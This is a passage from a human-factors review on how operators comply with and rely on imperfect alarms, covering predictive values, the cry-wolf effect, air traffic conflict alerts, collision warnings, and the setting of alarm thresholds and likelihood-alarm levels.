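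In the first experiment, students could not check the containers. Three groups had aids with NPVs of 98%, 93% and 86%, and PPVs of 10%, 30% and 50% respectively. By the second block, all 35 students in these groups were accepting at least 90% of the green lights, so even those who knew that nine in ten alerts were false relied on silence. This is a weak test, however, because the students had no evidence of their own and could only have guessed which green lights were wrong.

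The second experiment is more telling because students could check. The group with the lowest PPV, 10%, checked almost no green lights. The next group had a higher PPV but checked more, because its NPV was lower. If reliance required a high PPV, as Wiczorek and her colleagues suggest, the first group should have checked many green lights.

Manzey and colleagues did not design the experiments to look for crossover, and the PPV rose whenever the NPV fell, so they could have missed a small effect of false alarms. The students also had unusually good information, because after a practice block the researchers showed them exactly how many correct alerts, false alarms, misses and correct silences the aid produced. Someone who knows that a green light is right 98% of the time does not need to judge it by the false alarms. This may explain why the results differed from those of the digit experiment,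 but testing it directly would require giving one group such figures and letting another learn from experience.

### Whether trust is the link

Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found the clearest separation between compliance and reliance. They had 88 participants fly a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was sometimes 90% and sometimes 60% reliable. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others. The false alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance. This double dissociation is much harder to explain with a single underlying form of trust than the single dissociation in Onnasch and colleagues' flight simulation.

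The participants also rated their trust in three respects: how well the system performed, how it worked (its process) and what its designers intended it to do (its purpose). Chancey and Handley used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. Trust helped to explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but the evidence favoured the view that it played no part in the effect of misses on reliance. Chancey and Handley conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust. An operator may check more often simply because she knows that the aid misses some events.

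In the high-risk group, however, false alarms indirectly affected reliance through trust in the system's process. Chancey's *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, attributes the influence of false alarms on both compliance and reliance to perceptions of how well the system performed. So even the experiment that separated the two responses most cleanly showed some sign of the asymmetric link, and it did so under high risk, the same condition in which Wiczorek and Meyer found more rechecking. The indirect effect is a statistical estimate, and the experimenters did not manipulate trust itself.

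Other work also casts doubt on whether trust is the main cause of operators' behaviour. Chancey (2013), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, had already suggested that other variables might predict responses better than trust. Schwark and Rice, in *An affect-trust (A-T) model with regards to technological errors*, found that people's feelings accounted for almost all of the effect of smoke detector errors on trust, whether the errors were false alarms or misses. Both kinds of error may therefore affect trust through feelings and still lead to different behaviour.

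Most of these experiments treated misses and false alarms as equally serious, which is unrealistic for many AI systems. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* points out that a miss may kill someone on the track, whereas a false alarm may only delay the train. People might therefore judge misses more harshly, contrary to many earlier findings. An AI that marks locations in an image can also make both errors at once, by overlooking a real target and highlighting a harmless spot. The train study cites a fault detection experiment by Müller and colleagues (2024) in which this combination was more harmful than the two errors were separately. None of the three hypotheses covers this case, because the alert and the miss occur together.

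## Rare events, low predictive value and ignored alarms

In most of the experiments described so far, the event occurred in about half of all trials. Fires, collisions and engine failures are far rarer, so most alerts about them are false even when the aid is accurate. Ignoring such alerts is often reasonable, but it is a mistake when the event is so serious, or checking so easy, that even a probably false alert deserves a response.

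### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

Suppose an aid detects 95% of events and gives a false alarm in 5% of uneventful cases. Its d′ is about 3.3, better than any of the imperfect aids discussed above. With a hit rate h, a false alarm rate f and a base rate p, Bayes' theorem gives

PPV = h × p / [h × p + f × (1 − p)]

The table applies this to 100,000 cases at four base rates.

| Base rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | False alarm rate | Share of alerts that are false | PPV |
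|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 5% | 32% | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 5% | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 5% | 98% | 1.9% |

The aid is the same in every row. As events become rarer, it has fewer to detect and more uneventful cases that can produce a false alarm. Between the first row and the last, false alarms only double, but correct alerts fall by a factor of 500.

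The alerts are informative even in the last row. An alert from this aid multiplies the odds of an event by h/f, or 19, at any base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, it raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 54. Raising the aid's threshold until half of its alerts were correct would make it miss about half of the events.

People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. The false alarm rate is the proportion of uneventful cases that trigger an alert. Most uneventful cases produce no alert, and operators notice the alerts, so they experience the share of alerts that are false. Someone who hears that an aid has a false alarm rate of 5% may expect 19 out of 20 alerts to be right, but that is true only in the first row of the table.

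*The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites a road test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system. They received about one warning per 100 miles, and 0.45 false alarms over the same distance. False alarms were therefore rare, at about one every 220 miles, but nearly half of the warnings were false.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) examined this problem in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, before such systems were common. Reliable, cheap radars and accurate algorithms were already available, but collisions are so rare that few warnings would precede a real near-collision. Song and Wolfe (2026) say in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* that data from everyday driving have since confirmed this prediction.

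One remedy is to warn of a more common event. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) cites a proposal by Zabyshny and Ragland to define the dangerous event as a loss of safe distance instead of a collision. More alerts would then count as correct, although most would still concern situations that would have ended harmlessly.

### Slower responses and matched response rates

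Researchers usually cite Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984) for the cry-wolf effect. Responding slowly after many false alarms can be sensible, although the effect's name suggests a failing.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), people did a tracking task while responding to warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged accurate tracking and fast responses. People responded quickly when the positive predictive value (PPV) of the warnings was high and mostly slowly when it was low. In between, their response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow, as if they either dropped the tracking task at once or left the warning for later. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were fast at PPVs of 39% and above, and most were slow at 25%.

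Getty and his colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to optimal given the payoffs. At a PPV of 25%, a person who dropped the tracking task for every warning would do so needlessly three times out of four.

Choosing which alarms to answer is harder to justify. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. If 75% of alarms were true, they responded to roughly 75% of all alarms. The rest responded to every alarm or to none.

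Matching, or responding to alerts at the same rate as they are true, lowers accuracy when a person cannot tell true alerts from false ones. At a PPV of 75%, a person who responds to every alert is right 75% of the time, but one who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because the skipped alerts are as likely to be true as the answered ones. At a PPV of 10%, ignoring every alert gives 90% correct decisions and matching gives 82%. If misses are much worse than false alarms, answering every alert may be best, but answering a random share of alerts still cannot beat the better of answering all and answering none.

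People also match probabilities in simple betting tasks. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that they do so even when they cannot identify or exploit any pattern, so looking for patterns may not fully explain matching. Many of them agree that always choosing the likelier option is better once someone describes it to them. People who match also score lower on a test of the tendency to reconsider a tempting first answer. Matching therefore seems to be an intuitive response that people can override if they think of the alternative, so training could plausibly reduce it.

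Average response rates can make matching look more common than it is. In the first chemical plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could not check whether a red light was correct. The average response rate rose with the PPV, from about 16% of alerts at a PPV of 10% to nearly all at 70% and 90%. At PPVs of up to 50%, the averages looked like matching. But of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of alerts, three answered nearly all of them, and only 16 answered some and ignored others.

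The students who answered only some alerts tended to answer more than matching would predict. They answered 20% at a PPV of 10% and 66% at a PPV of 50%. Manzey and colleagues think these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm and chose a compromise. The three students who answered nearly every alert resemble the people in Meyer's experiment who kept responding to worthless warnings.

Participants who ignored alerts at PPVs below 50% made the choice that earned the most points, because a miss and a false alarm carried the same penalty. At exactly 50%, answering and ignoring earned the same number of points on average, but ignoring left more time for mental arithmetic. The groups with PPVs of 50% or less completed more arithmetic problems than the groups with higher PPVs.

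### What changes when operators can check

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let students check a container's true state, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms had PPVs of 10% or 30%, only two ignored more than half of the alerts in the second block, and none ignored nearly all of them. Most students checked most alerts, even when nine out of ten were false.

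Students with the least reliable alerts made the right decision after 98% of them, compared with 82% for students whose alerts had a positive predictive value of 70%. The second group accepted many alerts without checking, so they acted on some false ones.

Checking made students more accurate but took time. In the three groups with PPVs of 50% or less, students completed about 61 arithmetic problems per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment, where students could not check. Some of this checking was wasteful under the points scheme. At a PPV of 10%, a check gained an average of 0.4 points over ignoring the alert, but it took eight seconds, enough time to earn about one point from arithmetic. At a PPV of 30%, the gain was 1.2 points, so checking was roughly worthwhile.

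Making the checks longer changed little. In the third experiment, a full check took about 14 seconds, long enough to earn more than 1.5 points by doing arithmetic instead. Checking was therefore the worse choice at a PPV of 30% as well, but students still checked most alerts. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of them.

A heavier workload had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, students had a third task, opening and closing valves in sequence. With a PPV of 10%, they now ignored most alerts, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. With a PPV of 30%, checking was still the most common response. The cry-wolf effect therefore depends partly on operators' other tasks, so a design that works on a quiet shift may fail on a busy one.

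Students checked more at a PPV of 30% than at 70%, although ignoring an alert at 30% and accepting one at 70% would each be wrong 30% of the time. Manzey and colleagues suggest that students considered misses worse than false alarms, perhaps because they were playing the part of chemical plant operators. Another possibility is that people find it easier to excuse an error made by following an aid than one made by ignoring it.

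### When ignoring an alert is a mistake

An operator who cannot check an alarm should act, by the rule derived earlier, if the PPV exceeds U/(1 + U), where U is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. For the aid in the table above, acting is worthwhile at a base rate of 1% if a miss is more than about five times as costly as a false alarm, and at a base rate of 0.1% if it is more than about 53 times as costly. Ignoring a smoke alarm with a PPV of 2% is therefore a mistake if responding means walking outside for a few minutes, but perhaps not if it means shutting down a factory.

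Operators who can check an alert have an option between responding fully and ignoring it. A glance at a gauge may take so little effort that it is worthwhile even when 98% of alerts are false. Ignoring such alerts altogether is then hard to justify, unless the operator already knows about the problem or has something more urgent to do.

Delaying a response can also be rational, because evidence often improves with time. A controller watching two aircraft approach each other may learn more from the next few radar updates than from the alert. Waiting is dangerous when the event develops quickly, because there may be too little time left to prevent it.

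These calculations also depend on whose effort and harm they include. An operator has to deal with every false alarm, while others may suffer most of the harm from a miss. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend binding rules when a miss would be very harmful and operators cannot check the alarm. Airline pilots, for example, normally have to follow their collision avoidance system's instructions without first judging how likely an alert is to be true.

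### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers often have good evidence of their own. They get a conflict alert when two aircraft may soon come too close, and a low-altitude warning when an aircraft may descend below the safe minimum. Both appear on the radar display, sometimes with a sound.

Senior managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked for a study of these alerts in June 2006, after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna. In both cases, the controllers seemed to have missed an alert or responded to it badly. A month later, the National Transportation Safety Board described the same problem in 11 accident investigations, giving Allendoerfer and his colleagues a further reason for the study. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) point out in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that much of the evidence about unhelpful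 alerts had until then been anecdotal.

The FAA team examined radar data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings. In the table, "en route" centres handle aircraft between airports, and "terminal" facilities handle those near airports.

| | Conflict alerts | Low-altitude warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No response, en route | 62% | 91% |
| No response, terminal | 44% | 61% |
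| Response came before the alert, if there was one | 67% | 68% |
| Estimated share of nuisance alerts | 81–87% | 87–97% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation. Many were very brief, so either the controller had already dealt with the problem or it had resolved itself. Most of the apparent non-compliance was therefore harmless, and requiring a radio call for every alert would have added work for little benefit.

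Allendoerfer and colleagues use "nuisance alerts" to mean alerts that are valid under the system's rules but give the controller no useful information. For example, two aircraft may be flying toward the same point, with one due to turn away in 12 seconds. The controller knows about the turn, but the software projects both current paths forward and gives an alert. Other nuisance alerts concern a problem that the controller is already solving or one that a colleague is responsible for.

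Even harmless alerts can have dangerous consequences if people try to silence them. The FAA report describes an earlier accident investigation that found someone had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. This made every warning quieter, including the true ones.

The accident investigations and the FAA data do not establish that false alerts caused controllers to overlook real danger. Controllers may have missed the alerts because they were hard to see or hear. The FAA team's *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (2008) also describes controllers who acted independently of an alert, or delayed their response to one until they had more information. A researcher who looked only for quick responses after alerts would mistake both behaviors for distrust.

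*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested directly for a cry-wolf effect, which some people had partly blamed for aircraft collisions. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), describes radar data for 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and did not have more losses of separation. As in the FAA study, controllers often acted before the alert.

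This is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect among these controllers, but it does not rule one out elsewhere. The study compared only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. The average PPV was also 53%, well above the 25% at which Getty and his colleagues found mostly slow responses. The share of bad alerts was lower than in the FAA study, probably because this study used a narrower definition. An alert about a real conflict can still be a nuisance to a controller who has already noticed it.

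*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a system covering West African upper airspace over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, which gives a positive predictive value of 0.6%. The system gave about one alert a day, but only two were true, so controllers had almost no opportunity to learn that an alert could matter.

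### False alarms and unnecessary alarms

Operators may forgive an alert that proves unnecessary if they can see why it occurred, as when a car briefly drifts into the driver's lane and moves back. Lees and Lee call these *unnecessary alarms* and distinguish them from false alarms that seem random, such as a warning on an empty road. Signal detection theory counts both as false alarms.

Lees and Lee tested the difference with 64 drivers in a simulator. Each driver's 27-minute drive included 12 harmless events, such as a parked car adjusting its position, and five dangerous ones that required braking or steering. One group had no warning system, and a second received accurate warnings of the five dangerous events. The other two groups received those five warnings plus 12 extra ones. In one group, the extra warnings accompanied the harmless events. In the other, they came 100 metres before or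 after those events, so that they appeared random. The systems used by these last two groups both had a PPV of 29%.

Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms but only 35% of the random ones. Traffic explains part of this difference, because a car moving into the lane is a reason to brake even without a warning. But drivers who received unnecessary alarms braked at the harmless events more often than the other groups, who met the same events without a warning.

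The two kinds of alarm also had opposite effects on responses to true warnings. At four of the dangerous events, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including those with the accurate system. Drivers who had received random alarms slowed down less and steered more, much like drivers with no warning system. Lees and Lee think the drivers who had received random alarms responded late and then had to swerve. At the fifth event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, the researchers found no differences between the groups.

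Trust ratings followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, drivers rated their trust at 2.5 for the system with random alarms, 3.3 for the accurate system and 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms.

Compliance therefore depends on more than the PPV, since drivers responded very differently to two systems with the same PPV. Lees and Lee suggest that unnecessary alarms show drivers what the system detects. These alarms may also have given drivers practice, because the harmless events were milder versions of four of the dangerous ones. The experiment was small and lasted less than half an hour, and drivers who received unnecessary alarms every day might come to find them annoying.

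The same distinction might explain why controllers in the study by Wickens and Rice showed no cry-wolf effect. Most nuisance alerts in air traffic control have a visible cause, such as two aircraft on converging paths, so controllers can understand an alert even when they do not need it. None of these field studies tested this explanation.

### Road hazard warnings that drivers did not use

Song and Wolfe tested whether drivers would tolerate warnings that came at the wrong time or for no reason. The participants, mostly young drivers, watched dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds. Three quick beeps warned them of a hazard but did not indicate where it was.

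In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and participants reported whether it was on the left or the right. The beeps came between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after, and 20% of the clips had no beep. The beeps sped up responses at every timing, by about 400 milliseconds for the earliest ones. Accuracy stayed above 90%, although it fell by about three percentage points with the earliest beeps. Drivers could therefore benefit from warnings that were badly timed and sometimes missing.

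The second experiment added false alarms. Only half of the clips contained a hazard, and 48 new participants had to decide whether there was one before reporting its side. For one group, the PPV of the beeps and the NPV of the silences were both 80%. For the other, both were 50%, so the beeps carried no information. The beeps did not make participants in either group faster or more accurate when a hazard was present, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. In clips without a hazard, participants answered faster if there had been a beep, which shows that they had heard the beeps.

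Participants were rational to ignore the uninformative beeps, and they lost little accuracy by ignoring the others. They located hazards correctly about 93% of the time. If they were equally good at telling hazardous clips from safe ones, the contingent criterion model implies that perfect use of the beeps would have raised their accuracy only to about 95%. Using the beeps could still have helped them respond faster, as it did for participants in the first experiment.

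Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a limited number of false alarms in a session, regardless of what share of alerts are false. Simulator studies in which imperfect warnings still helped typically included eight false alarms or fewer, while Song and Wolfe's participants heard at least 20. But such a limit cannot be the whole explanation, because in the first chemical plant experiment, students whose alerts had a PPV of 70% received about 37 false alarms over two blocks and still responded to nearly every alert.

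Those students could not see inside the containers, whereas the drivers could see the road. An alert is more useful to someone with little evidence of their own, and the drivers in the video experiment gave their full attention to short clips. In Lees and Lee's simulator, half of the drivers also searched for phrases on a touchscreen. At four of the dangerous events, these distracted drivers released the accelerator sooner with any of the three warning systems than without one, even when most of the warnings they had received were random.

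## Setting the alarm threshold when a person makes the decision

Raising an aid's threshold makes its alerts more believable but also makes it miss more events. For an alarm that acts by itself, such as a sensor that turns on sprinklers, the formula β* = U × (1 − p)/p gives the best compromise. When a person makes the decision, they may catch an event the aid missed, or may ignore a correct alert, so the best threshold depends on how they respond to alerts and to silence.

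### Finding both thresholds together

According to Sorkin and Woods, designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. To find the best threshold for the alarm and operator together, a designer can vary the alarm's threshold, adjust the operator's two criteria each time, and look for the lowest overall penalty for misses and false alarms. Meyer and Kuchar used the same procedure to find the highest d′eff. The table shows the search for the lowest penalty in their earlier example, in which operator and alarm both have a d′ of 1, half of the cases are signals, and a miss carries twice the penalty of a false alarm.

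| Aid's c | Cost per 1,000 cases, aid alone | Cost per 1,000 cases, ideal operator with aid |
|---|---|---|
| −0.69 | 405 | 349 |
| −0.3 | 422 | 345 |
| 0 | 463 | 347 |

The aid does best alone with a threshold (c) of −0.69, but the aid and operator together do best when the aid's c is close to −0.3. Misses are worse than false alarms, so an aid acting alone needs a low threshold. When an operator makes the decision, the operator's own criteria already reflect this, so the aid can give alerts less readily.

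The difference between the best and worst settings in the last column is only about 1%. Sorkin and Woods, however, concluded that designers could achieve large gains by adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload. Their operator examines the data only after an alarm, whereas Meyer and Kuchar's ideal operator has evidence about every case. That means Sorkin and Woods's operator cannot catch anything the aid misses, so the operator and aid together can never have a higher hit rate than the aid alone. Each alarm also takes time to examine, and an operator who gets too many may not examine them all.

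### One aid with two thresholds

Suppose an aid with a d′ of 2 monitors 10,000 cases, 1% of which contain an event. An engineer can give the aid a lax threshold or a strict one.

| | Lax (c = −0.5) | Strict (c = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 93% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 31% | 2.3% |
| Alerts | 3,148 | 275 |
| Correct alerts | 93 | 50 |
| False alarms | 3,055 | 225 |
| Misses | 7 | 50 |
| PPV | 3% | 18% |
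| Chance of an event despite silence | 1 in 1,026 | 1 in 194 |
| Ideal shift in ln β after an alert | −1.11 | −3.09 |
| Ideal shift in ln β after silence | +2.34 | +0.67 |

The lax aid detects 43 more events than the strict aid and gives 2,829 more false alarms. If the aid acted alone, the lax threshold would therefore be better when a miss was more than about 65 times as harmful as a false alarm.

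An operator should comply much more with the strict aid's alerts and rely much more on the lax aid's silence. She would have to check about 1,000 of the lax aid's silent cases to find one event, compared with about 200 of the strict aid's. But she may not rely on the lax aid as much as she should, because in some experiments false alarms weakened reliance even when silence remained just as accurate. If so, she would have thousands of alerts to deal with and still spend time monitoring the silent cases.

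### From alerts to detected events

An operator who cannot check alerts has to act on them or ignore them. Acting on the lax aid's alerts is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 33 times as bad as a false alarm, while the threshold for the strict aid is 4.5 times. An operator for whom a miss is 20 times as bad should therefore act on every strict alert and ignore every lax one. She would respond to 50 events with the strict aid and none with the lax one.

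If the operator can check alerts, her time limits how many events she finds. If a check takes one minute and always reveals the truth, checking every alert takes 52 hours with the lax aid and less than five with the strict one. The next table shows how many of the 100 events she would find if she had time for 1,000 checks and could not tell which alerts were more likely to be real.

| Aid's threshold | Alerts | Events found with 1,000 checks |
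|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | 10 |
| Lax (c = −0.5) | 3,148 | 30 |
| Intermediate (c = 0.32) | 1,000 | 75 |
| Strict (c = +1) | 275 | 54 |

With the strict aid, the operator finds 50 events by checking the alerts and about four more by spending her remaining time on cases without an alert. The best of these thresholds produces exactly as many alerts as she can check. An engineer who didn't know how much time she had could easily choose a threshold at which she would find far fewer events.

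An operator using the lax aid must answer at least 54% of its alerts to do as well as one who answers every alert from the strict aid. It is uncertain whether real operators would answer that many. In the chemical plant experiments of Manzey and colleagues, most students checked most alerts at a PPV of 10%, but ignored most of them when they had a third task. The lax aid's PPV is 3%, lower than any the team tested. Operators who matched their response rate to the PPV would do badly with either aid, finding about three events with the lax one and nine with the strict one.

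The choice also depends on whether the operator examines every case anyway, as a baggage screener does. Suppose she has a d′ of 1, makes errors independently of the aid and uses it ideally, and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. With the strict aid, she catches 22 of the 50 events the aid misses, but also raises many more false alarms. The lax aid is still better at this ratio, but its advantage is about half what it would be if each aid acted alone.

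### The argument for lax thresholds

Designers usually defend a lax threshold by arguing that a miss can kill someone, whereas a false alarm wastes a little time. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, give this as the reason systems that search sonar images for naval mines typically alert readily. The argument is sound if someone properly examines every alert.

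A lax threshold can increase the number of misses it was meant to reduce if people learn to ignore the alarm. *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm set to detect the faintest smoke, whose owners learn to ignore it. The designer and the operator may also weigh misses and false alarms differently. Suppose the organisation considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but the operator, who has to deal with the false alarms, considers it only 20 times as bad. The designer would choose the lax aid over the strict one and expect seven misses. If the operator could not check the alerts, she would have good reason to ignore them all, which would result in 100 misses.

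An experiment at the Technical University of Berlin produced a milder version of this reversal. Sixty students managed a simulated chemical plant in which 30% of containers were faulty. They could repair a container but not check it first, and they also had to order chemicals. All the aids had a d′ of 1.7, but the PPV was 43% for the one with a lax threshold and 69% for the one with a strict threshold. Given these figures, the lax aid itself would have missed about 3% of faulty containers and the strict aid about 26%. Yet students using the strict aid left the fewest faulty containers unrepaired.

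The payoffs help explain this result. Students lost the same number of points for a miss and a false alarm, so it was better to ignore alerts with a PPV of 43% and act on alerts with a PPV of 69%. The experiment does not show that a strict threshold would also reduce misses where people have a strong reason to act on unlikely alerts.

In the cockpit experiments described earlier, pilots did better with the aid that had the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that higher false alarm rates can be justified because aids prone to misses harm performance, and pointed to their ratio of four false alarms to each miss. In the example with a 1% base rate, even the strict aid gives 4.5 false alarms for each miss. The lax aid gives more than 450, so the cockpit result does not support the lax setting in that example.

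### Thresholds set by the user

The best threshold depends on the operator and the situation, so one option is to let operators set it themselves. Botzer and colleagues tested how well people do this. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students had to accept or reject products they could not see, using only a red or green light. They chose the light's threshold and could change it after every ten products. The researchers told them how common faults were and what each error would cost.

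Some students saw the positive and negative predictive values that each threshold would produce, others saw its hit rate and correct rejection rate, and the rest saw neither. When the base rate of faults rose from 15% to 85%, the best ln β fell by 3.5. Students who saw the predictive values lowered their ln β by about 3.6, while those who saw the hit and correct rejection rates lowered theirs by about 1.2. Students who saw the predictive values also lost fewer points per product than those who saw neither (8.7 against 11.8).

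All groups adjusted too little to the costs. Reversing which error was more expensive should have moved ln β by 1.7, but students moved it by less than 0.5 on average. Their explanations suggest this was because many wanted about 95% certainty for one kind of outcome and at least about 80% for the other, which left them little room to consider costs.

This rule worked well when the best threshold depended mainly on the base rate. It failed in a second experiment, with 57 students, for one combination of costs and base rate in which misses cost much more than false alarms. The best ln β was −0.86, but students who saw the predictive values chose 0.39 on average, setting the aid to avoid false alarms when they should have set it to avoid misses. Those who saw the hit rates chose −0.41.

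Botzer and colleagues predict that the same rule would lead to extremely high thresholds for very rare events, though they did not test this. For the aid with a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1%, a user who insisted on a PPV of 80% would need a c of about 2.7. The aid would then detect only about five of the 100 events.

The researchers recommend calculating the threshold and setting it automatically where possible. They cite an earlier experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998) in which people moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. These people still performed nearly as well as those whose aid automatically adjusted to the optimal threshold, so a badly chosen threshold does not always reduce performance much.

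Users outside the laboratory have less information than Botzer's students. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, identify two obstacles to finding the right setting: users react strongly to false alarms, and the information they need is hard to collect. Suppose the lax aid from the example monitors 100 cases a day. Its user gets about 31 false alarms every day but only one miss every 15 days, and may not learn of the miss. From experience, the user has a strong reason to raise the threshold but almost no information about the events the aid would then miss.

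### Different thresholds for different operators

An organisation could instead set the threshold according to each operator's skill, but it is not obvious whether less skilled operators need a laxer or a stricter one. Gadala and colleagues illustrate this with a collision warning for drivers. Novices overlook more dangers, which favours a lax threshold, but they may also brake suddenly at false alarms that an experienced driver would disregard, which favours a strict one.

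The team tested this with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted words but did not suggest corrections. Forty-seven people each edited four passages within a time limit, two with a lax setting and two with a strict one. In each easy passage, the lax setting highlighted every misspelling and nine correct words, while the strict setting missed six misspellings and highlighted three correct words, so each setting made nine errors.

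On easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the lax setting, while the weaker editors did better with the strict one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the lax setting, and the threshold made almost no difference to the better editors. The evidence that the best threshold depends on skill alone is weak, since only one of eight tests was significant. Three of four tests supported the claim that it depends on both skill and difficulty.

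People's preferences did not show which setting worked better for them. Of the 35 participants who preferred one version of the spell-checker, no reliable majority chose the one with which they had made fewer errors. More skilled participants chose no better than others. Gadala and colleagues conclude that suppliers should test each aid with realistic users and tasks, and base their advice on the results.

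The operator of a plant or vehicle often prevents the events that the aid is meant to detect. Meyer and Bitan (2002), in *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings*, point out that this lowers the positive predictive value (PPV) of an imperfect warning, and they demonstrate the effect in a process control experiment. Suppose a skilled operator using the strict aid prevents half of the events, so that the base rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. The aid then gives 25 correct alerts and about 226 false alarms, and its PPV falls from 18% to 10%.

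The alarm's silence is more trustworthy for the skilled operator, because the chance of an event during silence also halves. If the consequences of each decision are the same for everyone and the operator has no evidence besides the alarm, the better operator should comply less and rely more. A manager who compared response rates might notice only that the best operator ignored the most alerts. An aid acting alone would also need a higher threshold when events are rarer. With a d′ of 2, halving the base rate raises its optimal criterion, c, by about 0.35.

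### Alarms with several levels

A single threshold discards information, because a case just above it produces the same alert as one far above it. A *likelihood alarm* uses two or more thresholds to give different alerts, such as a red alarm for a probable event and an amber warning for a possible one. An operator could respond to red alarms at once and leave amber warnings until there is time.

Combining the lax and strict thresholds from the example gives these messages:

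| Message | Cases | Events | Share with an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 275 | 50 | 18% |
| Amber | 2,873 | 43 | 1.5% |
| Silence | 6,852 | 7 | 0.1% |

An operator with time for 1,000 checks would check all the red cases and 725 of the amber ones, and find about 61 events, twice as many as with the lax threshold alone. She would find 75 with one threshold matched to her time. The amber warning is too broad to help much, since an amber case is only slightly more likely to contain an event than a case chosen at random. A likelihood alarm therefore needs well-placed thresholds too. Its advantage is that it can suit both a busy operator, who answers only red, and one with time to spare.

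Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a signal or from noise. The researchers concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily add to the demands on it. But the study had only four participants, and the advantage over a yes-or-no alarm appeared only under heavy workload.

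In a later, larger experiment with the simulated chemical plant, 60 people used either a yes-or-no alarm or a likelihood alarm, which gave the same total number of alerts but showed only the most certain ones in red. People trusted the likelihood alarm more, complied more with its red alerts, and did better at judging containers and ordering chemicals. Being able to check containers improved people's judgements with either alarm, but only those with the yes-or-no alarm completed fewer orders as a result.

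This comparison cannot show whether people benefited from the extra level or from the stricter threshold for red. The Berlin experiment addressed this by testing three-level and four-level likelihood alarms alongside the lax and strict yes-or-no alarms. Only the four-level alarm and the strict yes-or-no alarm improved the joint d′ over the lax alarm. The strict alarm also led to fewer misses than either likelihood alarm. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to likelihood alarms may therefore come from comparing them with a yes-or-no alarm whose threshold was too low.

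Several other experiments found little or no benefit. In the cockpit experiments, Colcombe found that adding an intermediate alert did not offset the drawbacks of a lower threshold. However, the levels in that display indicated how close two aircraft would come, not how likely the alert was to be correct. Bartlett and McCarley found that the format of an aid's advice did not affect how much people depended on it.

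Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, kept the aid's d′ at 2 and varied only its thresholds. Participants searched for an unusual cell among similar ones, either alone or with an aid. A yes-or-no aid classified every trial and was right 84% of the time. Three graded aids marked the harder cases as uncertain and were right on 90%, 94% and 96% of the rest. All four aids improved detection. The graded aids improved it slightly more than the yes-or-no aid, but this was only a trend.

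Extra levels may even reduce performance, according to *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026). Graduate students searched simulated X-ray images of subway passengers' bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items, which appeared in 30% of the images. An automated aid used either two labels, "danger" and "safe", or four, adding "warning" and "possible safe". The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

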